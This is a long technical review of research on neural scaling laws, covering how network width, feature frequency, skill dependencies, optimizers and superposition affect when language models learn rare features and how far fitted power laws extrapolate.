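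A rare feature becomes stable at the width given by the utility rule. In the first example above, a network of width 9 can learn the rare feature only by giving up a more useful feature of the common task, and later updates reverse the exchange. At width 10, the rare feature is more useful than the weakest feature the network would otherwise keep for the common task, so it stays.

To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, Huang and colleagues varied the spacing of a rare task while keeping its overall share at about 0.06 percent. They withheld the task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch.

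The spacing of the rare examples mattered as well as their frequency. With longer gaps between batches of rare examples, every network retained less of the rare task at the end of training, and the drop was much larger in narrow networks. With the longest gap, narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. Networks of medium width learned the task only when the gaps were short.

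Two features with the same frequency could therefore have different thresholds if one appeared at regular intervals and the other in clusters. Real text might contain many such differences, since an article about an obscure composer can repeat a fact several times, and that fact may then not reappear for thousands of batches.

### Inserting rare tasks into ordinary text

Huang and colleagues next trained five OLMo models, from a family of language models with open training code, at nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most of the growth came from width, which rose from 64 to 4,096. The smallest model had 8 layers and the others had 16. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 steps.

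A natural task can appear in text in so many forms that its frequency is difficult to measure. The researchers therefore invented two tasks that were unlikely to occur in the training text. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each one a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, and the model must predict a third token that indicates whether the first value is lower than the second. In the modular addition task, the correct third token is the one whose value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

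Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half went into the training text and half into the test, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing the training pairs. It had to work out something about the hidden values.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which the paper describes as roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, 50,000 training steps would include about 5,000 examples, or each training pair about once.

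Larger models learned both tasks, comparison and modular addition, at lower frequencies than smaller models. They had a lower loss on the training pairs and were more accurate on the test pairs. When the only difference between runs was the frequency of the comparison task, models learned it earlier when it was more frequent. In modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, where a model first memorizes examples and only later answers new ones correctly.

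The spacing between examples mattered here too. Huang and colleagues inserted one comparison example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, or up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the loss on the task.

When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of different sizes with the same average loss on ordinary text also had roughly the same loss on the task. Larger models reached any given loss with less training, but the relation between the two losses hardly changed with model size.

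At a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the relation no longer held. Small models first improved on the task in step with larger ones, then leveled off one after another at different losses. Larger models had a lower loss on the task than smaller ones at the same average loss, and also at the same compute. Average loss therefore did not determine how well a model had learned the rare task. A forecaster who saw only the early part of a small model's curve would also have had no warning that it would level off.

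### What changed inside the models

A model could do well on the comparison task by placing the 100 tokens in order of their hidden values. Huang and colleagues found such an ordering along a single direction in the first layer. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another's, the model's answer changed to match in 96 percent of cases, so the model was using the ordering to answer.

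For modular addition, the features measured were Fourier modes, repeating wave patterns that networks can use to do addition that wraps around at 100. Models developed the relevant features faster when they were larger or when the task was more frequent, and models with more of these features were usually more accurate on the test pairs.

The evidence for interference in the gradient updates comes from runs with 100 comparison examples in every hundredth batch. Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the task and calculated the gradient for these neurons from all 10,000 pairs as a reference direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this reference and the gradient from each batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

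In batches containing the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. For the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch. The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

These figures are weaker evidence of forgetting than the spacing experiments. A positive similarity means ordinary text was moving the neurons in a helpful direction, so the average of 0.10 does not by itself show that it was erasing the task. The large variation is more relevant, because it could overwhelm the weak signal from a few rare examples. The measurements also cover only selected neurons in one layer of three models.

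Huang and colleagues describe the language-model results as supporting evidence with several limits. They did not test larger models or models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks OLMo learns from ordinary text, and much rarer tasks might behave differently. They varied only frequency in these experiments because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They also think small models may fail for other reasons, including limits on what the models can represent and how efficiently they use data.

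These results suggest that increasing a task's frequency in the training data might sometimes take less compute than training a larger model to learn it. If so, a forecast based on one training set could fail once a developer changed the mixture of text.

### Whether more data can replace size

Huang and colleagues also argue, independently of their experiments, that scaling laws imply that a large model learns part of the data that a sufficiently small model could never learn, even with infinite data. They compare the loss of compute-optimal models, which they take to fall as N^(−0.34), with the loss of models trained on infinite data, which they take to fall as N^(−0.46).

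In the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, not the 0.46 and 0.51 attributed to it. The values 0.46 and 0.51 look more like the exponents for how the best parameter count and amount of data grow with compute, which are both close to one half.

The two curves also have the same exponent in the standard formula. The calculation that shows this is not in the paper, but it needs only the condition for compute-optimal training:

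α_N × A/N^α_N = α_D × B/D^α_D

The data penalty is therefore α_N/α_D times the parameter penalty. Adding the two penalties gives the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model, and removing the data penalty gives the reducible loss with infinite data:

Compute-optimal: (1 + α_N/α_D) × A/N^α_N

Infinite data: A/N^α_N

Both fall as N^(−α_N), so infinite data reduces the reducible loss by the same factor at every size. In the corrected fit, the factor is 1.95. A small model with N_s parameters can never match a compute-optimal model with N_l parameters if:

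N_l/N_s > (1 + α_N/α_D)^(1/α_N)

The right-hand side is about 7 with the corrected exponents and about 10 with the original ones, so a small model still cannot catch up with one that is larger by this factor. On the corrected fit, no model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss, however much data it had. A model half Chinchilla's size could match that loss with 2.5 times as many tokens, and a model one fifth its size would need about 70 times as many.

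No one can train on infinite data to test the formula, and it may not hold far outside the runs used to fit it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that power laws need not continue indefinitely. Even if the formula is right, it implies only that the small model has a higher average loss. The small model might be slightly worse on every token without lacking any particular feature.

The link to rare tasks comes from the experiments. Huang and colleagues extended training on the regression problem from 100,000 to 1 million steps, but narrow networks still did not learn the tasks that exceeded their capacity according to the utility rule.

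### Skills that depend on other skills

The utility rule treats features as independent, but a model may need to learn some skills before it can learn others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with four small parity tasks and one composite task. In each small task, the model had to compute the parity of a separate set of 4 bits out of 64. In the composite task, it had to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits.

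When each task supplied one fifth of the examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. The successful networks typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, about 40 million of them from the composite task. When the composite task supplied all the examples, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion, even though that is about 50 times as many composite-task examples as the typical successful network needed.

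To learn the composite task directly, a network must find the right set of 16 bits among 64, out of about 490 trillion possible sets. A network that can already compute the four small parities only needs the parity of those four results, which is a much easier problem. Michaud and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their findings. It fits their observation that networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, because the second layer can combine results from the first.

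The composite task was easier to learn when it was less frequent, because its components took up the rest of the data. Forecasting from its frequency alone would have given the opposite result. If a skill in a language model depends on a much rarer one, the rarer skill may determine when the model can learn either. However, Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that it is unclear whether real tasks have such strong dependencies. In many fields, developers can train specialized models without a broad dataset.

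Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a similar dependence with three equally frequent tasks. Two were to compute the parity of separate pairs of bits, and the third was to compute the parity of all four bits. The network began to improve rapidly on the third task just after it had mastered the other two. When Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it, so the two smaller tasks had helped the network learn the original one.

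The researchers also simulated a chain of three skills in which each skill depended on the one before it. The simulated network learned the skills in the order of the chain, even though the last skill was the most frequent and the first was the least frequent. Because they had built the dependence into the equations, the result shows how a chain of prerequisites would affect the learning order, but not how common such chains are in text.

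*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) includes prerequisites in its definition of learning. In this theory, skills belong to levels, and a model learns a skill only after it has learned all the necessary skills on the level below and at least one concept associated with the new skill.

Language models show some evidence of such an order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each first reached fixed levels of accuracy on a range of tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.81. Models usually learned composite tasks after their components. The models' internal representations of other tasks also predicted progress on held-out simple composite tasks, explaining 68 to 84 percent of the variation.

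A consistent order makes forecasting more promising, since larger models might learn tasks in the same order as small ones. It does not show that prerequisites cause the order, because composite tasks may also be rarer or harder than their components. Those differences could produce the same order across models trained on similar text.

The order of the training data seems to matter less. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula, which present examples in a planned order. The main experiments trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Training went through the same broad phases under every ordering, though the curricula affected its stability, mostly in the smallest models. The phases are too broad to show whether the models also learned individual rare features in the same order.

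### How the optimizer changes the timing

Even when skills are independent and equally difficult, how long they take to learn depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Liu and colleagues used Adam, a widely used optimizer, to train a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If the time to learn a task were inversely proportional to its frequency, the rarer task would have taken ten times as long. It took about twice as long, and most of the progress on it came after the network had finished learning the common task.

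They explain this with a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in parameter space. Under ordinary gradient descent, the size of each step is proportional to the gradient, so a rarer skill advances more slowly. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. At first, the common skill has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient almost disappears, and the rare skill then determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the rare skill takes about as long to learn as the common one did.

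In simulations with gradient descent, the time to learn a skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With sign gradient descent, the second skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the first, however rare it was. Results with Adam were between these two.

If many skills follow one another in this way, the time needed to reach the k-th skill is proportional to k. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino model. In the quantization model, that time is instead proportional to 1/p_k, and therefore to k^s. In the Domino model, loss falls as a power law in training time, with exponent s − 1, the same as α_N.

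The Domino model would account for the nearly equal exponents in the corrected Chinchilla fit, which the quantization model did not predict. The two exponents would then give nearly the same value of s, 1.35 and 1.37. The Domino model would also lower the forecasts of how much data rarer features need. A feature ten times rarer would need about 5.5 times as much training instead of 10, and one a thousand times rarer would need about 170 times as much instead of 1,000.

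The parity experiments only partly support the Domino model. It predicts that the loss in the quantization paper's experiment falls during training with an exponent of 0.40, close to the measured 0.45. But it predicts that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask is proportional to p^(−0.71), and the measured p^(−0.81) lies between that and the quantization model's prediction. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several Adam settings, the exponents varied, and with the settings that worked best they tended to lie between the two models' predictions. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes how networks scale.

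There is also a reason to doubt that very rare features would benefit. In a more detailed version of the model, all the skills share each training step. If q_i is the fraction of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then:

dq_i/dt = −η × p_i q_i/(w + Σ_j p_j q_j)

Here η sets the overall speed, and w is the part of each step lost to noise. The equation implies that when the network has learned 99 percent of a common skill, it has learned 37 percent of a skill ten times rarer and 4.5 percent of a skill a hundred times rarer.

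The learning time has two parts. One depends on how much the network has to learn across all its skills, and the other, the noise term, is proportional to w/p for the skill. When a skill is rare enough, the noise term is larger, and learning time is again proportional to 1/p. Language models probably have many features in this range. A feature that helps on one token in 100 million would be missing from about 96 percent of OLMo's batches of 4 million tokens, so most updates would contain no information about it.

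Nam and colleagues also suspect that networks learn in stages, because the parameters that help with frequent skills change much faster than those that help with rare ones. This might explain why their calibrated forecasts worked for real networks, even though their theory treats skills as separate and skills in real networks share neurons.

The optimizer may even change which skills a network learns. In a simulation with 40 skills and only 10 parameters, Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with the Lion optimizer learned some skills almost completely and failed at others. Which skills it learned was partly random, and it missed some frequent skills while learning rarer ones. Forecasters would need to recheck thresholds measured with one optimizer before applying them to a model trained with another.

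### Common skills that are hard to learn

A skill can also appear late because it is difficult. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the network learned the parity of four unrelated bits much later than the two-bit tasks, even though it was just as frequent. Michaud and colleagues found that networks failed to learn a 16-bit task even when it made up all the data.

Networks learn these tasks late for a different reason than they learn low-utility tasks late. Learning the 16-bit parity would reduce a network's loss considerably, so its utility is high, but gradient descent has almost no signal to start from. Measuring both frequency and utility would therefore still not be enough to predict when a network will learn the parity.

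The artificial tasks in the OLMo experiment may differ in a similar way. They had the same format and the same number of possible pairs, but when Huang and colleagues compared internal features across model sizes, they used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison task and 7.8 × 10⁻³ for modular addition, more than 3,000 times higher. This choice suggests that addition needed many more examples, although they do not report the ratio between the two thresholds. If so, a forecast for addition calibrated on the comparison task could have been wrong by a large factor.

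A model's loss on a token can stay high because the model has not learned a rare feature, because a common skill is difficult to learn, or because the text is unpredictable, and the loss alone does not show which of these is the cause. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to speed up the training of GPT-2 small by giving more weight to rare skills. They had no way to count the skills, so they treated a high loss as a sign of rarity. The method helped most when they used it for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Using it for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training. They suspect that the later weighting favored tokens that no model could predict.

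## What changes when a model represents more features than it has dimensions?

The linear networks that Huang and colleagues analyzed can represent only m features at width m, so they keep the m features with the highest utility and lose the rest. Language models are not linear, and they may be able to keep a rare feature, though less accurately, through superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Width would then not set a sharp cutoff, and the steepness of the loss curve might not depend on how common the features are.

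### How features share dimensions

A model of width m represents its input internally as a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Each feature has a direction in that space. An active feature shifts the point along its direction, and later layers can read the feature by measuring how far the point lies along that direction. If two features have perpendicular directions, activating one does not change the value read for the other. An m-dimensional space contains at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

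A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes the two false readings, so the network recovers all three features exactly. Errors appear when two features are active together, because each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. This interference seldom occurs if the features are rare.

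The benefit of representing more features than dimensions depends on how the network decodes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension. When the features are rare enough, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, but any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### A toy model with adjustable superposition

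Elhage and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, built a small network to study superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted it to measure how loss changes with width. Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 2. In most of the experiments, an average of one feature was active per input. The network compresses the input x to m numbers, h, and tries to reconstruct it:

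h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

W is an n-by-m matrix of adjustable weights, and its i-th row, W_i, is the direction for feature i. The list b contains one adjustable offset per feature. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over features and averaged over inputs. The length of W_i is near 1 if the network represents feature i and near 0 if it does not.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Positive weight decay shrank the rows of rare features to almost nothing and left roughly m features represented, which is weak superposition. Negative weight decay pushed every row toward a length of 1, so the network represented all n features with overlapping directions, which is strong superposition. This let them compare the two regimes on the same data and at the same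 width. Their largest networks had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

### Weak superposition: loss from missing features

When a feature is missing, the network's output for it is zero, and the squared error is the square of the feature's value. This averages 4/3 when the feature is active. If the network represents the r most common features perfectly, its loss is:

L = 4/3 × (p_(r+1) + p_(r+2) + … + p_n)

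The sum in brackets is the total frequency of the missing features. The quantization model has the same sum, with quanta in place of features, so it is a case of weak superposition. If p_k is proportional to k^(−s), with s > 1, and r is about m, the loss is proportional to m^(−(s−1)).

The trained networks closely matched this calculation. With s = 1.2, the exponent is 0.2, and doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent. When Liu and colleagues used frequencies that fell exponentially or linearly with rank, instead of as a power law, the loss no longer followed a power law either.

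### Strong superposition: loss from overlaps

Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes mainly from overlaps between their directions. The overlap between features i and j is the dot product W_i · W_j, which is 0 if their directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical unit vectors. When feature j is active, it adds an error proportional to W_i · W_j to the value read for feature i, so the squared error is proportional to (W_i · W_j)².

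Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among ν directions in m dimensions, the size of the largest overlap is at least:

√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this is 0.5, as in the example above. When ν is much larger than m, it is close to 1/√m, so the squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width then halves the squared error, and the result does not depend on the features' frequencies. The ReLU and the offsets remove part of the error, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does not change the exponent.

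The experiments agreed with this prediction. The measured exponent for width was 1.01 ± 0.05 when the frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with s = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At the same width, networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than those with weak superposition.

The overlaps can all be as small as possible only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about m²/2. In the trained networks, about m²/2 of the more common features had rows slightly longer than 1 and squared overlaps close to 1/m. Liu and colleagues describe these features as strongly represented. The rarer features had shorter rows and larger overlaps, and some of those overlaps hardly shrank as the network became wider.

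In the worst case, the error on these rarer features does not shrink at all. Their share of the loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2. With power-law frequencies, that total is proportional to (m²)^(−(s−1)), or m^(−2(s−1)). Liu and colleagues found that one rule described the measured exponents, α_m:

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(s − 1)}

| Frequency exponent s | Width exponent, weak superposition | Width exponent, strong superposition |
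|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule for strong superposition is an observation that does not follow from adding the two sources of error. If one part of the loss fell as 1/m and the other as m^(−0.7), their sum would eventually fall with the smaller exponent, 0.7. The measured exponent was instead the larger of the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that training changes the overlaps so that the faster-falling part accounts for most of the loss, but they could not derive this or predict exactly where the exponent changes.

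The rule comes from networks with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with widths from 50 to 150, where m²/2 always exceeds the number of features, the exponent stayed near 1 for s below 1.5. For larger s, it rose above 1 but stayed below 2(s − 1). The result for moderately unequal frequencies is therefore better supported than the formula for very unequal ones.

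### Evidence from four families of language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and used the matrix that turns the final internal representation into token predictions as W. Every token had a row of nonzero length, although the vocabularies had many more tokens than the models had dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the measurements were too noisy to fit a line.

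They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted:

L = C/m^α_m + L_0

The fit used the same C and α_m for all the models but allowed L_0 to differ for each combination of model family and text. The fitted α_m was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate came from the Chinchilla models, where the number of parameters grows as m^2.52. Multiplying 2.52 by the corrected parameter exponent, 0.35, gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

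Token frequencies had an exponent s close to 1. If language models dropped rare tokens, as in weak superposition, the width exponent would be s − 1, which is almost zero, so wider models would hardly improve. For tokens, the measured width exponent therefore fits strong superposition much better.

However, tokens are a poor substitute for the features that a forecaster cares about. A model must be able to output every token in its vocabulary, which favors keeping a direction for each one, but nothing requires it to represent the birthplace of a minor composer. There are also too few tokens to test what happens beyond m²/2 features. At a width of 317, m²/2 already exceeds a vocabulary of 50,000, and Liu and colleagues note that language models are generally wider than this limit requires. The results show that models represent rare tokens, but not whether they also represent tens of millions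 of rarer facts and concepts.

The loss measurements also don't isolate the effect of width, because the larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Some of the improvement attributed to width must come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues expect the error from limited depth to fall at a similar rate, which would leave the combined exponent near 1. In their conference slides, they report a fit that separates the two, with an exponent of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth.

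The decline in overlaps is also weak evidence that overlaps cause the loss. Randomly chosen directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m too, so almost any set of well-spread directions would show the same decline.

### What the loss curve can no longer reveal

Liu and colleagues do not discuss forecasts of individual features, but their rule affects such forecasts. The width exponent gives s under weak superposition, but under strong superposition an exponent of 1 is compatible with any s up to about 1.5, and even with frequencies that do not follow a power law. Someone who measured an exponent of 1 and wrongly assumed weak superposition would conclude that s was 2.

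The same problem applies to the parameter exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit. In the quantization model, α_N = 0.35 means s is 1.35. Under strong superposition, the same value means the loss falls roughly as 1/m in models whose parameter count grows as m^2.52, and the exponent contains almost no information about the features.

A forecaster would then have to measure feature frequencies directly, because s still affects when a model has room for a rare feature. Suppose a feature becomes strongly represented when m²/2 reaches its rank, and parameter counts grow with width as they did in the Chinchilla models. Although s = 1.5 and s = 1 would produce the same width exponent, a feature a thousand times rarer than one already learned would need about 330 times as many parameters if s is 1.5, and about 6,000 times as many if s is 1.

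### A different timetable for rare features

Strong superposition also changes how many features a model can represent well. The table compares the width needed for a feature of a given rank in each regime.

| Rank of feature | Width if a model represents m features | Width if a model strongly represents m²/2 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 450 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,400 |
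| 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 4,096 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 14,000 |

A model with a width of 4,096 would represent only 4,096 features under weak superposition, but under strong superposition it would strongly represent about 8.4 million. Suppose there are 100 million features, their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and an average of one is active per token. The feature at rank 4,096 would occur about once in 78,000 tokens, and the feature at rank 8.4 million about once in 160 million. A feature could therefore be about 2,000 times rarer under strong superposition before this model has trouble representing it.

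The figure of 8.4 million is a rough guide rather than a hard limit, because it counts the directions that could all have the smallest possible overlap. If a model can tolerate a fixed amount of overlap, many more directions fit, and Liu and colleagues point out in their slides that the number can grow exponentially with width. The estimate also covers only storage. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them, so a model might be wide enough to store the answers but too narrow to compute them.

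Whether a model has learned a feature also becomes a matter of degree. Under weak superposition, the error on a feature drops from its full value to almost zero when the network becomes wide enough. Under strong superposition, a feature has a direction at every width, and the error from interference shrinks gradually as the network widens. If interference adds 0.8 nats to the loss each time a feature is used at a width of 1,024, the toy model suggests that it would add about 0.2 nats at a width of 4,096.

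This would make some forecasts easier, because small models would already show partial progress on a rare feature, and researchers could extrapolate from it. Progress on features beyond rank m²/2 might be much slower until the model was wide enough to represent them strongly.

### When a model still leaves features out

In the experiments on strong superposition, negative weight decay forced the network to represent every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, removed weight decay from the toy model and examined which features the network then represented. They began with equally common features.

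Wide networks represented every feature, but narrow networks represented only some, even though all the features were equally useful. The narrow networks still represented more features than their width m, which is the strict limit for a linear network. The critical width m*, the smallest at which a network represented every feature, depended mainly on how many features were active at once.

A missing feature costs the same amount at any width. A represented feature suffers interference in the representation, which increases with the number of active features and falls as the network becomes wider. A network does better to represent another feature only if the added interference costs less than leaving the feature out. When the features are numerous and only a small fraction are active, with values between 0 and 2, the approximate theory by Guo and colleagues gives:

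m* ≈ a × ln(n/a)

Here a is the average number of active features per input. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active, the formula gives a critical width of about 265. In the experiments, the networks represented all the features at widths of 350 and above. The m²/2 estimate, which ignores how many features are active at once, gives a width of only 141.

The critical width for a language model is unknown because no one knows how many features it uses or how many are active on each token. If there were 100 million equally common features and 100 were active on each token, the formula would give a critical width of about 1,400. With 500 active, it would be about 6,100. By this formula, a model with a width of 4,096 would represent every feature in the first case but leave some out in the second.

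According to the formulas, extra width below the critical width mostly makes room for additional features. Above the critical width, every feature already has a direction, and extra width reduces the error on all of them. The predicted error on a represented feature is m*/(2m) times the error on a missing one, so a represented feature would still have half the error of a missing one at the critical width and 5 percent of it at ten times that width.

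When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks tended to represent the common ones first. More unequal frequencies raised the critical width and lowered the loss. The loss fell slowly below the critical width, at a rate that depended on the frequencies, and approximately as 1/m above it. Frequency therefore matters again for narrow models, and rare features have something like an acquisition threshold. The paper does not give an exponent for narrow models that a forecaster could use to calculate s.

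The division into represented and missing features was clear only when s was no more than about 1. At s = 2, row lengths changed gradually with rank, with no obvious cutoff between represented and missing features. The theory also uses squared error and has not been tested on the features of a language model. Guo and colleagues cite some indirect support from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a language model and found that the loss reached a floor when the models were below a critical width.

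If language models have a critical width, researchers might be able to use the change in slope to estimate the number of features and other statistics of language, as Guo and colleagues suggest. These estimates would describe the features as a group, but a forecaster could not use them to identify which features a particular model lacked.

### Learning features one at a time or together

The results above concern fully trained networks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which networks learn features during training in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the output of a fixed "teacher", which multiplied each feature by a set amount. The k-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to k^(−s) and a multiplier proportional to k^(−b), so rarer features could also contribute less to the output.

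Without superposition, each feature has its own adjustable number in the student network, and the time needed to learn it is proportional to 1/p, so common features come first. The loss falls during training with an exponent of:

(s + 2b − 1)/s

If all the multipliers are equal, b is 0 and the exponent is (s − 1)/s, the same as in the quantization model. Experiments with 1,024 features matched the formula closely.

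Chen and colleagues then compressed the features into fewer dimensions with a random matrix that stayed fixed during training. The exponent in the middle of training was about 1 for every combination of s and b they tested. With s = 1.1 and b = 0, it would have been 0.09 without superposition. The student no longer learned features in order of frequency. Its errors on common and rare features fell together because many features shared the same adjustable weights.

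If language models learned this way, the forecast that a feature ten times rarer needs ten times as much data would be wrong. But the task may favor shared learning, because when b is 0, the correct output equals the input. The same adjustment then works for every feature, so training on common features also helps with rare ones. Grammar may have this property to some extent, but learning one composer's birthplace does not help a model learn another's.

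The toy model's random directions are also simpler than the directions in a language model, which training can rearrange. Even in the toy model, the exponent of about 1 held only for part of training, before the student's limited width stopped further progress.

### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore combine the result for width with separate arguments about depth and training time. They propose that the loss of a large, well-trained language model has the form:

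L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and c_D, c_m and c_ℓ are constants to be fitted. The exponent of 1/3 for data comes from softmax, the operation that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, softmax shrinks the gradients, which slows learning. The depth term arises because many layers make similar corrections, so their errors partly average out.

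The formula also accounts for a parameter exponent of 1/3. A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Because the best ratio of width to depth is constant, the number of parameters N should grow in proportion to m³, which makes 1/m proportional to N^(−1/3). For a compute-optimal model, the data, width and depth terms contribute to the reducible loss in a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, so interference in the representation, which is the width term, would account for about a third of it.

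In this account, feature frequencies mainly affect the constants. For a forecaster, a constant is much less informative than an exponent because the model's architecture also affects it. Even if researchers could separate the two influences, many different lists of feature frequencies might produce the same c_m.

Liu and Gore describe universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing. They fitted the width and depth terms for Pythia with three adjustable constants and only six models, and acknowledge that this range of sizes is too narrow to be conclusive. The larger set of Chinchilla runs gave better support. The time exponent was more consistent, falling between 0.31 and 0.37 when they let it vary for four Pythia models.

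These values are far from the exponent of about 1 that Chen and colleagues found with superposition. Chen's student model minimizes squared error and does not use softmax, which may explain the difference. Liu and Gore interpret the result as early evidence for more than one universal set of exponents. If so, superposition alone does not determine how quickly loss falls with data. The papers supporting universal exponents are also not fully independent, since Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote all four of the toy-model and universality papers discussed here.

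*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* instead calculates the data exponent from the text and predicts values of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore say these values match the early training of language models, and they suggest that both accounts could be right at different stages. The data would affect the exponent early in training, while the model's predictions are uncertain, and softmax would fix it at about 1/3 once the predictions become more confident. If so, a forecaster might learn more about feature frequencies from early in a training run than from its final loss.

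Even if it were well established that loss falls as 1/m, where m is the model's width, that would not prove that superposition is the cause. Loss would also fall as 1/m if many neurons performed the same task and their independent errors averaged out, whereas in superposition many features compete for too few dimensions. Liu and colleagues consider the averaging explanation less relevant to language models, which have far more to represent than they have dimensions. But the two explanations have different consequences for rare features.

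A more direct test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width, as the weight-decay experiments did in the toy model. Liu and colleagues think stronger superposition might explain why nGPT, a language-model design that keeps its representation vectors at a length of 1, trains faster than a standard transformer. They did not test this, and the design could help for other reasons.

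## When does a scaling law hold outside the range it was fitted on?

A power law fitted to small runs continues at larger scales only if the same factor keeps limiting the loss. That factor may be too few parameters for the features in the data, too few examples of those features, too few training steps to learn them, or errors that come from the particular training sample. Each factor produces a curve with its own slope, so a forecast fails when a different factor limits the loss in large runs.

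### What limits the loss

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two regimes, each of which can apply to parameters or to data. In one, the resolution-limited regime, either parameters or data are practically unlimited, and researchers increase the other. For example, a very large model improves with more data because it can make finer distinctions between inputs. The exponent in this regime depends on the data and is usually between 0 and 1.

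In the variance-limited regime, researchers fix either model size or dataset size and increase the other until it is abundant. The loss then approaches a limit set by the fixed quantity. The remaining gap comes from chance, since two samples of the same text produce slightly different models. This gap is proportional to 1/D for a sample of D examples, and a similar argument makes it proportional to 1/m for a very wide network of width m. The exponent is 1 in both cases, whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 both for networks of about 1,000 parameters trained on much larger datasets and for very wide networks trained on about 100 examples.

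The two regimes can occur together. In the regression models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the scarcest resource always has a data-dependent exponent, while the more abundant ones have an exponent of 1. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the data-dependent exponents as more relevant to language models as long as developers keep increasing both parameters and data.

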